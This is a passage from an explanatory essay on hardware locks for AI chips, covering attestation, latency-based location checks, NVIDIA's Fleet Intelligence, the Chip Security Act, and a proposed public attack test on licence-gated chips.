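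Data centres have staff and several network links, so they could probably recover from an outage faster than the Chromecast owners did. But chips that train a model work in lockstep, so one that stops can interrupt thousands of others. If a licensing system wrongly refused one chip in 10,000 each week, a phone network could keep running normally, but a training run on 100,000 chips would lose ten a week, and its operator would have to keep spares ready.

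Buterin's universal signatures would prevent anybody from singling out one company or country, but any failure would affect every chip. The American policies closest to a chip lock instead identify individual chips.

### What exists in silicon

NVIDIA's data-centre chips already contain some of the parts a lock would need. According to TecnoAndroid, the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and that nobody has changed their configuration. This process, called attestation, uses the same kind of signed reply to a challenge that the ITU described for phones.

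It is much harder to build a chip that stays disabled even when its owner can tamper with it in a laboratory. Petrie's security blocks are meant to do this, but in 2025 they existed only as a design, and his case for them rested on reasoning about attacks rather than on results from attacking real chips. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that a company that started hardening its chips immediately would finish between mid-2025 and early 2028.

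It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a chip company has built a signature-gated prototype. A company has little reason to publicise one that its customers would dislike, and a prototype that had survived only the company's own tests would prove little. The important figure is how much it would cost someone outside the company to unlock a chip, and neither CNAS nor Petrie had a measurement of it.

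### Checking where a chip is

Location verification uses attestation to check whether a chip is in a country where it should not be. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. For example, a landmark in Singapore could check a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, its reply would take at least 17 milliseconds, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen. A slow reply does not show that the chip has been moved, because the network might have been busy.

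Researchers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on NVIDIA's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that the method would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests using it as a first alarm, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, now that AI can generate convincing footage.

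In December 2025 NVIDIA was showing customers its own software for estimating a chip's position from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. NVIDIA (2026) presents it mainly as a way for operators to monitor their chips' power use, temperature and faults and to confirm that the firmware is intact. The customer installs a small program on its servers that sends readings to a service NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA publishes the program's source code so that outsiders can audit it.

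NVIDIA says the software cannot disable a chip or change how it behaves. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought at the launch that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because an operator could decline to install it. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that all "neoclouds" (smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use it. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the purpose as letting customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

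Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to the company, and at 1.4 kilowatts each they would use about 140 megawatts. Patel said in the 2025 interview that Malaysia alone had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, so the covered chips' power use would equal less than 5 percent of that expansion. TecnoAndroid notes that NVIDIA has not given a date for the new requirement or said how auditors will check locations.

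An operator could also enrol most of its chips and leave out any it had resold. Someone would have to compare the enrolled chips with sales records to notice, which is why IAPS wants a central chip registry alongside the delay check. Phone networks face the same problem with IMEIs, but NVIDIA has far fewer customers to track than a phone maker.

### The Chip Security Act

Republicans and Democrats introduced the American bill on this subject, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), in the House on 15 May 2025. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* shows that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite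 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him something different in technical discussions. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not comment, so this is only his account. But less than three weeks later, the company made its own tracking software compulsory for a large group of customers.

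The committee's version is less demanding than the dispute suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department must require every advanced chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" for verifying whether it has been diverted. An earlier version gave the department 180 days. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic visits by auditors count. The department also has two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and may require them up to two years after that. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the basic requirement could arrive as late as December 2027 and any stronger ones as late as December 2030.

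The March text required the department to write a rule that "includes" a duty to report evidence of tampering. In the text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, the rule "may include" a duty to report when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location. The change matters for judging locks because compulsory reports would provide the first official count of how often people try to defeat security features on AI chips.

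The bill does not create a lock. The clause on kill switches quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* also covers geofencing and anything else that may hinder a chip's functions. If the department found a diverted chip, it could investigate the exporter but could not switch the chip off. Foster wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each one verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That would be much closer to Petrie's licences than to Buterin's pause.

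As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval the act needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law unless the White House gets it removed.

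### How each side can read the comparison

The case for chip locks is strongest against smuggling. A smuggler with a few hundred chips cannot spread the cost of a $30 million attack over enough of them to make it worthwhile. Large owners could, but they keep their chips in buildings that inspectors can visit. NVIDIA's software also went from a private demonstration to a condition of sale in about a year, after the industry had doubted that it would work. If a lock only has to make diverted chips less useful for a few years, the mining limiter's partial success might be good enough. These arguments are much weaker for a worldwide pause, in which the large owners are the ones with a reason to defeat the lock.

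Rohlf and others who think a lock only buys delay can cite the limiter as evidence. NVIDIA controlled every layer of the card, yet it first defeated its own lock by accident, and makers of mining software then broke it in little more than a year. A state would have more money and could open up the chips. But the limiter was never a serious attempt to keep out an attacker with physical access, so its failure is evidence about locks in firmware and drivers, not about thousands of checks built into the silicon.

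Opponents of kill switches are more concerned with the sequence of events in 2026 than with the engineering. Software that NVIDIA introduced as an optional maintenance aid became a condition of partnership and then a requirement for foreign customers, while one of the Chip Security Act's sponsors was already preparing a bill on licences. Each step had a reasonable public justification. If the licence bill became law, an American agency could stop a foreign customer's chips by letting their licences lapse, much as somebody in Washington or at SpaceX capped Ukraine's terminals. Opponents have to concede that the bill Congress is about to pass rules out reading it as a mandate for a kill switch, and that its sponsors could have proposed such a mandate but did not.

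### An open attack on a prototype

A well-funded public attack on a locked chip would tell us more about how far this record applies to AI chips than any further study of phones or games. Somebody would have to build a batch of chips with a licence check, give them to several independent teams, pay the teams for every chip they got working without a licence, and publish how long each chip took and how much it cost.

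Unlocking N chips costs roughly F + cN, or F/N + c per chip, where F is the cost of finding a way in and c is the cost of applying it to one more chip. If F is $20 million and an owner has 10,000 chips, finding the way in costs $2,000 per chip. If c is $200, unlocking adds $2,200 to the cost of a $30,000 chip, which any serious owner would pay. If c is $50,000, unlocking a chip costs more than buying it did. An owner might still pay that during a pause, when there would be no licensed chips to buy at any price. For the mining limiter, c was almost zero. The teams could measure c for a hardened chip by recording the cost of unlocking the first, tenth and hundredth, and they should also count the chips they ruin. If a third do not survive, an owner needs 15,000 chips to end up with 10,000 usable ones.

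Designers would learn more from a successful attack than from a failed one. If a team with $10 million unlocked the chips, the lock would be useless against anybody richer. If the team failed, that would be only weak evidence that the billion-dollar project Petrie has in mind would fail too. The organisers could make the test more like a real attack by giving one team the design files, since a state might steal them, and by letting the test run for two or three years, since the owners of gated chips would have at least that long before a pause. The teams should also attack the firmware and the maker's update process, because the mining limiter failed there. The organisers could publish the results at once and hold back the methods until the maker had fixed what it could.

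The same batch of chips could help estimate how often licensed chips would stop by accident. If 1,000 of them ran for a year and none stopped wrongly, the true rate would probably be below 0.3 percent per chip per year, by the rule of three. A second prize could go to any team that stopped somebody else's licensed chips, since an attacker might want that as much as a free chip. The test could not show whether the people in charge of the signatures would abuse them.

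The Chip Security Act would order the Commerce Department to assess stronger mechanisms, which would be an obvious occasion to pay for such a test. The department would have two years to finish the assessment, about as long as the teams would need. NVIDIA could also run the test itself, and if the locks did poorly, the result would support its argument that they are a bad idea.
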